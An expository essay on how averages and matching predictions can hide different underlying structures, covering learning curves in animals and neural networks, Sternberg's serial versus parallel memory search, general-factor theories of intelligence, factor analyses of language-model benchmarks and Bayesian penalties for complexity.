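Psychologists have known about the problem since at least the 1930s. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, describes their disagreement at the time over whether animals learn by trial and error or by testing hypotheses. Krechevsky insisted that researchers had to study each animal individually. Most of the field instead moved to faster experiments on groups of small animals, and the averaged curves encouraged the view that learning is slow and gradual.

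In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam systematically checked individual animals and found abrupt, often step-like rises from the untrained level to the final level, typically within one to ten trials. They concluded that a group average does not show how fast any one animal learns.

In experiments on honeybees, *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* found that most bees began responding early and then kept responding, while some never responded at all. The height at which the group curve levelled off was very nearly

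(how consistently responding bees respond) × (1 − share of bees that never respond)

If 30% of bees never respond and the others respond on 90% of trials once they have started, the group's response rate levels off at 63%, although no bee responds 63% of the time. The gradual rise before that point is mostly due to more bees starting to respond. By the time the curve peaked, about 91% of the bees that ever responded had started.

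Learning may not always be sudden. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* estimated separate learning curves for 20 rodents. Most transitions took about 10 to 20 trials, though some happened almost from one trial to the next, and some animals got worse for a while after improving. The estimates used windows of 19 trials, which may account for part of the apparent length of the transitions, because averaging over one animal's trials can smooth out a jump just as averaging over animals can.

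A sudden change in behaviour does not prove a sudden change in the animal's mind either. An animal might steadily gather evidence that a light predicts food but start responding only when the evidence passes some threshold. Its record would then show a clean step, just like that of an animal that worked out the connection all at once.

### Smooth training curves in neural networks

The same question arises for neural networks, where researchers can measure the network's internals as well as its behaviour. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights in many small steps to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts. Researchers usually plot the loss averaged over many examples, and the curve is mostly smooth.

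In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, that such a curve may be the sum of many abrupt gains. Suppose a network learns separate skills, the most common first, and the k-th skill matters in a share of cases proportional to 1/k². If each skill removes the same amount of loss from every case that needs it, the loss remaining after n skills is proportional to

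1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + …

which is close to 1/n. Each skill arrives in a single jump, but the hundredth lowers the loss by only a ten-thousandth as much as the first, so the later part of the curve looks perfectly smooth. A network that improved gradually at everything could produce the same curve.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for the jumps directly. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each of 5,000 answer digits during training and grouped digits with similar loss curves. The groups separated digits by their position in the answer but not by whether they required carrying a 1, and none showed a breakthrough after the overall loss flattened at step 1,000.

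Separating the examples was not enough, because one digit may depend on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each digit's loss a second time, by direction of movement in the space of possible weights. For a small training step, the change in loss on one example is approximately the sum, over a set of perpendicular directions, of

(slope of that example's loss in the direction) × (distance the weights moved in it)

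POLCA uses directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply and adds a correction for the curvature. It then clusters the learning curves separately for each direction. An older method, LCA, instead assigns the change in loss to individual weights.

| Curves clustered | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
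| Change in loss on each digit | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by weight (LCA) | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The carrying result is more persuasive because the clustering used no information about carries. Clustering each direction separately gives POLCA more chances to find a good cluster, and the first column reports only the best one. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because a cluster on one of the top two directions was already about 90% carries.

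The last column needs more caution. To locate a breakthrough, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a definition from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). For a curve f and a chosen interval Δ, the breakthrough is at the time t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the point where the slope increases most. Almost any curve has such a point, even a gentle one, so the formula finds the sharpest bend but doesn't show that the bend is sharp. The plotted curves do show some fairly sudden changes, but the 35.5% is not a count of curves that passed a test of abruptness.

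How a fall in loss divides into parts also depends on the choice of directions. If a loss falls by 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, then it falls by 2 along the diagonal between them and by 0 along the other diagonal, for the same total. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the best set of directions is an open question.

They also trained a somewhat larger network on English Wikipedia and found clusters for various grammatical constructions. When the loss fell for one cluster, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it rose for another, similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, and vice versa. These opposing changes partly cancel in an average, so a flat curve can hide changes just as a smooth one can.

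In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) found evidence of gradual change inside networks. The training sequences came from a random process that moved among three unseen states and emitted the letters A, B and C. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires calculating the probability of each state from the letters so far. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers encode these probabilities in their internal activity, where a linear function can recover them.

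Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps each and measured the error of this read-out during training. Both this error and the error in predicting letters fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, with no sign that the representation appeared suddenly.

One transformer trained for 100 million steps behaved differently later in training. Its read-out error reached a minimum at about 50 million steps, then rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was moving towards a representation close to the ideal one and passed even closer to the ideal on the way. This idea correctly predicted the levelling off before it appeared, though a simple version did not fit the measurements closely.

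He claims only a correlation between the representations and the predictions. The read-out error is an average over 1,024 sequences, so it could in principle combine many small jumps on different sequences, much as the ten learners' scores did. His smooth curve and the hidden jumps in arithmetic also come from different tasks, and they need not conflict.

### Sudden scores from gradual improvement

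A sharp rise in a score can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a language model's answer is ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
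| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

As accuracy per token rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60. Someone who saw only the whole-answer accuracy might think the model had suddenly acquired a skill.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. With 80% accuracy per token, accuracy on whole answers could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer contained two errors, to 80%, if every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong. A researcher who wants to know whether an improvement was sudden therefore has to score the tokens and the whole answers separately.

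### Sternberg's memory experiment

Response times raise a similar problem. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, asked how people check whether an item is in a short list they have just memorized. In his first experiment, eight students saw between one and six different digits on each trial, one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if it was in the list and another if it wasn't. Each student did 144 test trials and made errors on about 1% of them, so the interesting measurement was response time.

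The mean time rose from a starting value of 397 ms by 37.9 ms for each extra digit (standard error 3.8 ms). A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the mean times. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list of one, two or four digits for many trials, and the slope was 38.3 ms per digit.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorized digits one after another, at about 38 ms each. The 397 ms covers everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and moving the lever.

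He also inferred that people search the whole list, even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, a positive answer on a list of s digits would take (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average, because the match is equally likely to be in any place. A negative answer always takes s comparisons. The line for positive answers would then be half as steep as the line for negative ones, but the slopes were about equal. Sternberg pointed out that searching the whole list might be faster than stopping at a match, if stopping would require the brain to interrupt the search after every comparison to check for one.

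He did consider the alternative of a *parallel* search, which compares all the digits at once. If all the comparisons start and end together, the time doesn't depend on the length of the list, which contradicts the data. If they take varying times, the person has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six tends to be slower than the slowest of two. With independent comparisons whose times follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the average wait for s digits is

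m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

Going from one digit to two adds m/2, but going from five to six adds only m/6, so the curve flattens. Sternberg's data followed a straight line instead. He also applied an upper bound that covers independent comparison times in general, and his data rose more steeply than the bound allows.

### A parallel search with the same times

Sternberg's argument rules out parallel comparisons that don't affect each other. But people may have a limited capacity for comparing, so that each comparison slows down when there are more of them. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recalls that he and other researchers soon noticed that parallel models with limited capacity can produce Sternberg's straight line.

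To see why, suppose a serial search compares the digits one at a time in random order, and each comparison takes an exponentially distributed time with rate v (mean 1/v). The times between successive completions are then independent and exponentially distributed with rate v.

Now take a parallel search with the same total rate v, shared equally among the unfinished comparisons. With k of them unfinished, each has rate v/k. The probability that a particular one is still unfinished after a time t is e^(−vt/k), so the probability that all k are still unfinished is

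(e^(−vt/k))ᵏ = e^(−vt)

The gap before the first completion is therefore exponential with rate v, as in the serial search. The time left in an exponential process doesn't depend on how long it has already run, so the remaining k − 1 comparisons start afresh, each at rate v/(k − 1), and their total rate is v again. The same holds for every later gap. Each unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish next, so the order of completion is random, as it is in the serial search.

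The two searches therefore have the same distribution of finishing times. If 1/v is 38 ms, both take 152 ms on average to get through four digits, with a standard deviation of 76 ms. Both complete every comparison before an answer is given, so both produce equal slopes for positive and negative answers. This kind of experiment can't distinguish between them however long it runs, so the odds between them would stay at their prior value.

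The derivation assumes exponentially distributed times, so it does not apply to comparisons that always take exactly 38 ms. But Townsend in 1976 and Vorberg in 1977 proved similar equivalences for wide classes of serial and parallel models, so the problem is not limited to exponential times.

Some psychologists nonetheless continued to treat a rising straight line as a sign of serial search, on grounds of parsimony or plausibility. Townsend replies that parsimony is hard to measure and depends on the theorist. He gives the example of tasks in which the line flattens with practice, which suggests that people are approaching a parallel search with ample capacity. A theorist who called the early search serial would have to say that people switch to another kind of search, while one who called it parallel would only have to say that capacity increased.

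Townsend objects to calling the search serial by convention, even when the data cannot distinguish serial from parallel search, because researchers soon forget that it was a convention. He also points out that a flat line is good evidence of parallel search under some conditions, but a rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited.

### Slowing one item at a time

Researchers can learn more by changing the system. In a factorial experiment, they use one factor to slow the processing of item A and another to slow item B, for example by making each harder to see, and measure mean response times under all four combinations.

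Suppose each item takes 100 ms normally and 150 ms when slowed. If the person handles them one at a time and needs both, the total is 200 ms with neither slowed, 250 ms with one slowed and 300 ms with both. In an independent parallel process the person only has to wait for the slower item, so slowing the second item adds nothing once the first is slow. The interaction measures this:

(both slow) − (only A slow) − (only B slow) + (neither slow)

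| Process | Neither slow | One slow | Both slow | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both items needed | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Independent parallel, both needed | 100 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| Independent parallel, either is enough | 100 | 100 | 150 | +50 |

Time spent on seeing and responding cancels out of the interaction, provided that it is the same in all four conditions.

The signs are the same when the times vary from trial to trial. Let F(t) be the probability that item A is finished by time t when it is fast, F′(t) the same probability when it is slow, and G(t) and G′(t) the corresponding probabilities for item B. If both items are needed and the process is independent and parallel, the interaction equals minus the area under

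(F − F′) × (G − G′)

Neither bracket can be negative, because slowing an item never makes it more likely to be finished by a given time. The interaction is therefore zero or negative, and it is negative whenever the two factors have effects at overlapping times. With serial processing, the interaction is zero because the times add up.

These tests assume what Townsend calls *selective influence*, meaning that each factor changes only the processing of its own item. The parallel search with shared capacity breaks this assumption. When item A takes longer, it uses its share of the capacity for longer, which delays item B. Capacity is fully in use until both items are done, so the total time depends only on the total amount of work, and the four means are 200, 250, 250 and 300 ms. The interaction is zero, as in a serial process, so the factorial test with both items needed cannot exclude the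 parallel model that matched Sternberg's line.

A version of the task in which processing either item is enough to respond can separate the parallel and serial models. Suppose processing times are exponential, with a mean of 100 ms for a fast item and 150 ms for a slow one. If a parallel process splits its capacity equally, the first item finishes after an average of 100 ms when neither item is slow, 120 ms when one is, and 150 ms when both are, which gives an interaction of +10 ms. A serial process that starts with either item at random takes 100, 125 and 150 ms, which gives an interaction of 0. But if the slowed item is harder to see, people might start with the clearer one 60% of the time. The serial mean with one slow item would then also be 120 ms, and the two models would again have the same means. In that case the factor would change the order of processing as well as its speed, which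 selective influence also rules out.

An interaction near zero might only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one, and Townsend questions the statistical power of some studies that reported additive effects. Both factors also need to have a clear effect, since a factor that does nothing cannot interact with anything. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) adds that researchers have often confused the serial-or-parallel question with three others: when the search stops, whether the items' processing times depend on each other, and how much capacity there is. This matters because, in the table, changing only the stopping rule turns −50 into +50. Later versions of the method compare whole distributions of response times, which carry more information than four means.

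Psychologists still disagree about how people search memory in Sternberg's task. Emory University's teaching page *Scanning Short-Term Memory* says it is clear that people search the whole list serially, and reports that Sternberg reached the same conclusion when he reviewed the evidence in 2016. Other researchers, using different methods, have not reached it.

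## One general ability or many small ones

Different hidden structures can produce the same test scores, just as serial and parallel searches can produce the same response times. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The simplest explanation is that every test draws on a single general ability. Another is that each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them. AI researchers now find the same correlation between tests in the scores of language models.

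### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued from such correlations to a single factor, which psychologists call g. In his theory, a test score is the sum of a general factor that enters every test and a specific factor that enters only one. With g and every score rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,

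score on test i = aᵢg + sᵢ

The number aᵢ is the test's *loading*, which says how strongly the test depends on g. The specific factors sᵢ are independent of g and of one another, so two tests have only g in common, and their correlation is

rᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ

Three tests have three correlations and three loadings, so the formula can match almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test adds three correlations but only one loading, and the theory can then fail. It requires that

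r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄

because both sides equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. This is the *tetrad condition*. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the left side is 0.72 × 0.42 and the right side is 0.63 × 0.48, and both come to about 0.30. Now suppose tests 1 and 2 are verbal, tests 3 and 4 are arithmetical, and the correlations are 0.7 within each kind and 0.3 between them. The left side is 0.49 and the right side 0.09, so one factor cannot be enough.

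Spearman knew that some factors might affect several tests but not all, and he expected these *group factors* to produce clusters like the verbal and arithmetical ones. When a table of correlations satisfied the tetrad condition within sampling error, he took it as proof of a general factor.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that Spearman had tacitly assumed that group factors don't overlap. To keep psychology out of the argument, Thomson used dice. If one total uses nᵢ dice, another uses nⱼ, and c of the dice count towards both, the two totals have a correlation of

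c / √(nᵢnⱼ)

For example, totals of 20 and 21 dice with 5 in common correlate at 0.24.

Thomson designed ten "tests" out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test only, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five tests each, so no die came close to being general. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys, and then applied Spearman's own criterion. The criterion should give 1 when there is a general factor and zero or less when there are only group factors. It gave an average of 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01. (A correction for sampling error can push the figure above 1.)

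The dice did not satisfy the tetrad condition exactly. Their expected correlations differed from those of a true one-factor set by an average of 0.016, and Thomson calculated that detecting so small a difference would take more than 1,000 subjects.

He had also arranged the overlaps by hand. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, objected that the arrangement was artificial. But in a later chapter, *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, the overlaps are random and the same pattern appears. Suppose the mind has N independent elements, where N is large, and test i draws on each of them with probability pᵢ. Test i then uses about Npᵢ elements, test j uses about Npⱼ, and they have about Npᵢpⱼ in common. By the dice formula, the expected correlation is close to

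Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

If there are 1,000 elements and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the tests use 800 and 500 elements and have 400 in common, which gives a correlation of 0.63. Both sides of the tetrad condition equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), so it always holds. The correlations follow Spearman's formula with aᵢ = √pᵢ.

No single ability is common to all the tests. If ten tests each draw on a random half of the elements, only about one element in 1,000 is used in all ten, yet every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

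Spearman also replied that chance overlap was compatible with his own theory, and this reply has some merit. If T is the total of all of a person's elements, then T correlates with test i at √pᵢ, and among people with the same T, the tests no longer correlate with one another. T can therefore take the place of g in Spearman's equations. In both theories, one number can summarize a person's scores, but the theories differ on whether this number measures a single thing that causes the scores or is only a total of many separate things.

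*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's theory, whose elements he called bonds. A follow-up paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, calls the two theories statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Whether Spearman's theory is simpler depends on what we count. It has one hidden part that the tests share, while the other theory has hundreds or thousands. But each theory needs exactly one number per test, aᵢ or pᵢ, to predict the correlations, so counting unknowns favours neither, as with the two precincts.

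### Abilities that strengthen one another

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism. Abilities start out independent but help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from a lesson in arithmetic. In a simplified version with two abilities, each settles at its own limit K plus a fraction m of the other:

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

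If the limits are independent and equally variable, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is

2m / (1 + m²)

With m = 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, although the abilities have no common cause and share no elements. If more than two abilities all help each other equally, all the correlations are equal, so the tetrad condition holds again.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes how defenders of a general factor reply. Researchers have found positive correlations between tests in many populations and with many sets of tests, and there is some evidence of a general factor in mice. General-factor scores predict job performance, education and health. Perhaps most impressively, independently built sets of tests yield general factors that correlate at more than 0.95.

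These findings make it hard to dismiss g as an accident of one set of tests, but Thomson's theory also predicts most of them. Suppose two psychologists each build ten tests, and every test draws on half of the elements. People's totals on the two sets will correlate at 0.91, as they would under Spearman's theory with the matching loadings. People who have more of the elements will also do better at a job that requires many of them. Krakauer therefore separates *psychometric* g, the statistical regularity, from *psychological* g, a single capacity that causes it. The replies are strong evidence for psychometric g but much weaker evidence for psychological g.

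All three theories can fit the same correlations before training starts, but an intervention could help distinguish them. In the example with m = 0.5, training that raises the limit of the first ability by 3 points eventually raises that ability by 4 points and the other by 2. In Thomson's theory, training some elements helps only the tests that use them. In Spearman's, practice that improves only a specific factor helps only one test.

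### Factor analyses of language models

AI researchers can treat each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. One common method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is

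(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

At r = 0.5 this share is 60% for five tests and 55% for ten, so shares from different numbers of tests are not strictly comparable. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for human tests. The share for ten tests that each sample half of Thomson's elements would fall within that range.

Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three, roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a dominant general factor. But one factor fitted the correlations poorly, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the scores reflect achievement rather than intelligence.

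The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two factors. A general factor could underlie all three, but three correlations are too few to test whether one does.

More recent analyses mostly find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six domains of creativity. Krakauer looked at five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

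| Analysis | Language models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

There can be other factors even when the first is large. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components are larger than random data would produce.

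The largest comparison of possible structures is by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, who used more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They fitted six structures to the answers to individual questions and measured how far each was from the observed correlations (lower is better) and how well it predicted answers they had held back (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Five of the six were:

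| Structure | Distance from correlations | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

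The last structure, which is the most flexible, came closest to the correlations but was by far the worst of these five at predicting new answers. This suggests that it had fitted chance patterns in the sample. A preference for simplicity helps here, and held-back data provide an independent reason for it. But the simplest structure with a general ability, in the second row, did worse than the fourth, which Hardy and colleagues preferred. The third and fourth are nearly tied, although they differ on whether the general ability affects answers directly. All six structures understated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related.

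### Improvement over time

Unlike human test-takers, each new language model is built to beat earlier ones. A sample that covers several years will therefore contain old models that are bad at everything and new ones that are good at everything, which alone produces positive correlations between test scores.

Krakauer estimated how much of the general factor reflects improvement over time by removing the straight-line trend in scores against release date from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the general factor remained. But a straight line may not capture all of the improvement, and models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size and training.

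He also looked at models released close together. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialize. With only seven models in each group, the evidence for this is at best suggestive, and none of his tests showed a second component larger than chance would produce.

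Another of his findings is weaker than it seems. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, which he takes as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to almost zero. If the leftovers vary equally, their average correlation has to be

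−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

whatever the models are like. Krakauer found −0.24. The particular pairs that stayed positive, such as advanced mathematics with graduate-level science, may still tell us something, but the negative average does not.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, the expected score is

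1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

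This is a one-factor model with a curve in place of a straight line. It assumes one capability is enough, and produces a single number for each AI model even if that assumption is wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, describes it as the simplest statistical framework possible. Epoch AI has evidence that the simplification is reasonable. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, though it warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

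Researchers can use a single number to predict a model's score on a benchmark that nobody has run, compare models that took different tests, and track progress after older benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR.

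Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked at the components separately to see what the index leaves out. The first component explained about half of the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that counted most. The second, which was of borderline statistical significance, had positive weights on tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights on some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

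Some of this pattern is automatic, because a second component must be uncorrelated with the first and so will usually have both positive and negative weights. A model with a high score on it is therefore worse at mathematics than its general level suggests, but may still be good at mathematics. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores from similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

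Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern when it calculated separate indices for the two subjects. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since two recent Claude models had a mathematics index within 1 point of their general index.

A gap of a few points between a model's general index and its ability in one field can matter. Suppose a model has a general index of 155 but performs at 160 in mathematics. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, the general index implies a score of 50%, but the model should get about 74%. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may have a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

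Hardy and colleagues show that rankings can be sensitive too. When they re-ranked the leaderboard by their estimate of general ability, the overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% remained there.

Factor analysis may miss a weakness that all the models share. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. If every model in a sample fails a task, the scores on it don't vary, so the task has no effect on any factor.

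### From a factor to a part

A large general factor doesn't show that a language model contains a general-ability component, meaning a part that it uses on every benchmark. Suppose many companies each build ten separate programs for ten tasks, with no code or data in common, and sell the ten as one model. Richer companies spend more on all ten. If budget accounts for 80% of the variance in each score and the rest is independent, every pair of tasks correlates at 0.8 and the first component explains 82% of the variance, even though no product has any part that serves two tasks.

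Conversely, a general ability can exist without a general factor. If every model had the same excellent reasoning component and differed only in ten unrelated skills, their scores would not correlate and no general factor would appear. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, so it can miss a component they all share, and it can also produce a factor that corresponds to no component.

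In real models, size partly plays the role of the budget. Hardy and colleagues found that general ability rose reliably with the number of parameters, or weights, in the network. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, whereas size explained only 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Size is an incomplete measure of training compute, which also depends on the amount of data. Even a perfect correlation between general ability and compute would not identify the mechanism, because more compute might improve one general component or thousands of separate skills.

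Shared training data is another possible cause. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers optimize for known benchmarks. A developer who adds better material on mathematics, programming and science will raise all three scores, even if the network learns each subject separately. *AGC-Bench* addresses one such worry, since its creativity factor still explained 76.8% of the variance after a statistical adjustment for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but the adjustment does not remove every difference in training between the models.

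Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all tasks, so anything that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI says benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. It regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though such training might also generalize well.

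One test would be to give models an unusual task that none had trained on, and see whether the general factor predicted their scores. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

Researchers who can change a model have better options. They can train it further on one skill and measure which others improve, or disable parts of the network and see which scores fall together. Disabling different parts of the ten-program product would quickly show that its tasks are separate. An ordinary language model is a single network that learned all its tasks together, so its tasks more plausibly share parts. That inference is based on how such networks are built, and the correlations between scores add little to it. A part whose removal ruins every score may not be a general ability, since disabling the part that converts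 a question's words into numbers would have the same effect.

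## What could make the simplest model more likely to be true

Dalton's rule gave the right formula for carbon monoxide but the wrong one for water, so a preference for simple answers needs a justification. Most of the justifications that philosophers and statisticians have offered concern hypotheses that predict different data, such as a straight line and a wavy one through the same points. But serial and parallel models of search can predict exactly the same response times, so a justification that works for curves may not work for choosing between them.

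### The penalty built into Bayes' rule

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that Bayes' rule favours simple hypotheses automatically, even if the analyst starts with no preference for them. (Occam's razor is the usual name for the maxim that we should prefer the simplest explanation.)

Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, in some particular order. If the coin is fair, the probability of that sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. A more flexible hypothesis is that the coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of the sequence is then the average of p⁵(1 − p)⁵ over all values of p, which is

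5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2772

The odds in favour of the fair coin rise by a factor of 2772/1024, or about 2.7, so an analyst who began with even odds would end at about 2.7 to 1.

The flexible hypothesis can fit the data equally well by setting p to 0.5. It is less well supported because it also assigned probability to sequences with nearly all heads or nearly all tails, which did not occur. If there had been eight heads, the two probabilities would have been 1/1024 and 1/495, favouring the flexible hypothesis by a factor of about 2.1.

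The factor can be much larger. MacKay asks what rule produced the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4" fits, but so does a cubic rule that replaces each number x by

−x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11

and predicts −19.9 next. MacKay lets the first number and the added number each be any whole number from −50 to 50. He gives the cubic rule the same choice of first number and three fractions, with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. The data then have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 if the rule is to add some number, and about 2.5 in a trillion if it is a cubic of this kind. Simple addition wins by about forty million to one.

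These figures depend on the ranges, as MacKay acknowledges. If the coin's unknown bias could only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the fair coin's advantage would fall from 2.7 to about 1.07. MacKay calls the penalty an *Occam factor*. For one adjustable number, it is roughly the width of the range that is plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range that was plausible before.

Now suppose the tosses take place inside a sealed machine that reports only heads or tails. One hypothesis is that the machine contains a fair coin. Another is that it contains two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities q and 1 − q, and picks one of them at random before each toss. The chance of heads is then

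½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

for any q. Every sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1024 under both hypotheses, and averaging over the possible values of q leaves it at 1/1024. The two-coin machine has an extra coin, a device for choosing between the coins and an unknown number, but it incurs no penalty at all. The data never narrow the range of q, so its Occam factor is 1. Nor can the penalty separate the matching serial and parallel searches in Sternberg's memory experiment.

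Another common penalty, from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, has the same limitation. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit more of the random noise in a sample, so it fits that sample better than it will fit the next. Akaike showed that this inflates the logarithm of the likelihood L, on average, by d, the number of adjustable numbers, so his criterion ranks models by log L − d. Norton points out that Akaike derived this correction from assumptions about sampling, including that the true hypothesis belongs to the model, without needing to assume that nature is simple. Changing q does not change the probability of any sequence, so q cannot fit noise, and Akaike's reason for a penalty does not apply to it.

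A Bayesian comparison can even favour the model with more unknowns. In the district where group A makes up 40% of the voters and overall turnout was 50%, one model gives both groups the same turnout rate, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Another gives each group its own independent rate, with the same prior for each. Two independent rates tend to average out, so the two-rate model puts more probability on totals near the middle. Its probability density at 50% is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, compared with 1 for the single-rate model. An analyst who started with even odds would therefore favour separate rates by about 1.67 to 1. This preference comes entirely from how she spread her prior over the rates. If her priors had made each total as probable under one model as under the other, the odds would not have moved.

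### Solomonoff's prior over programs

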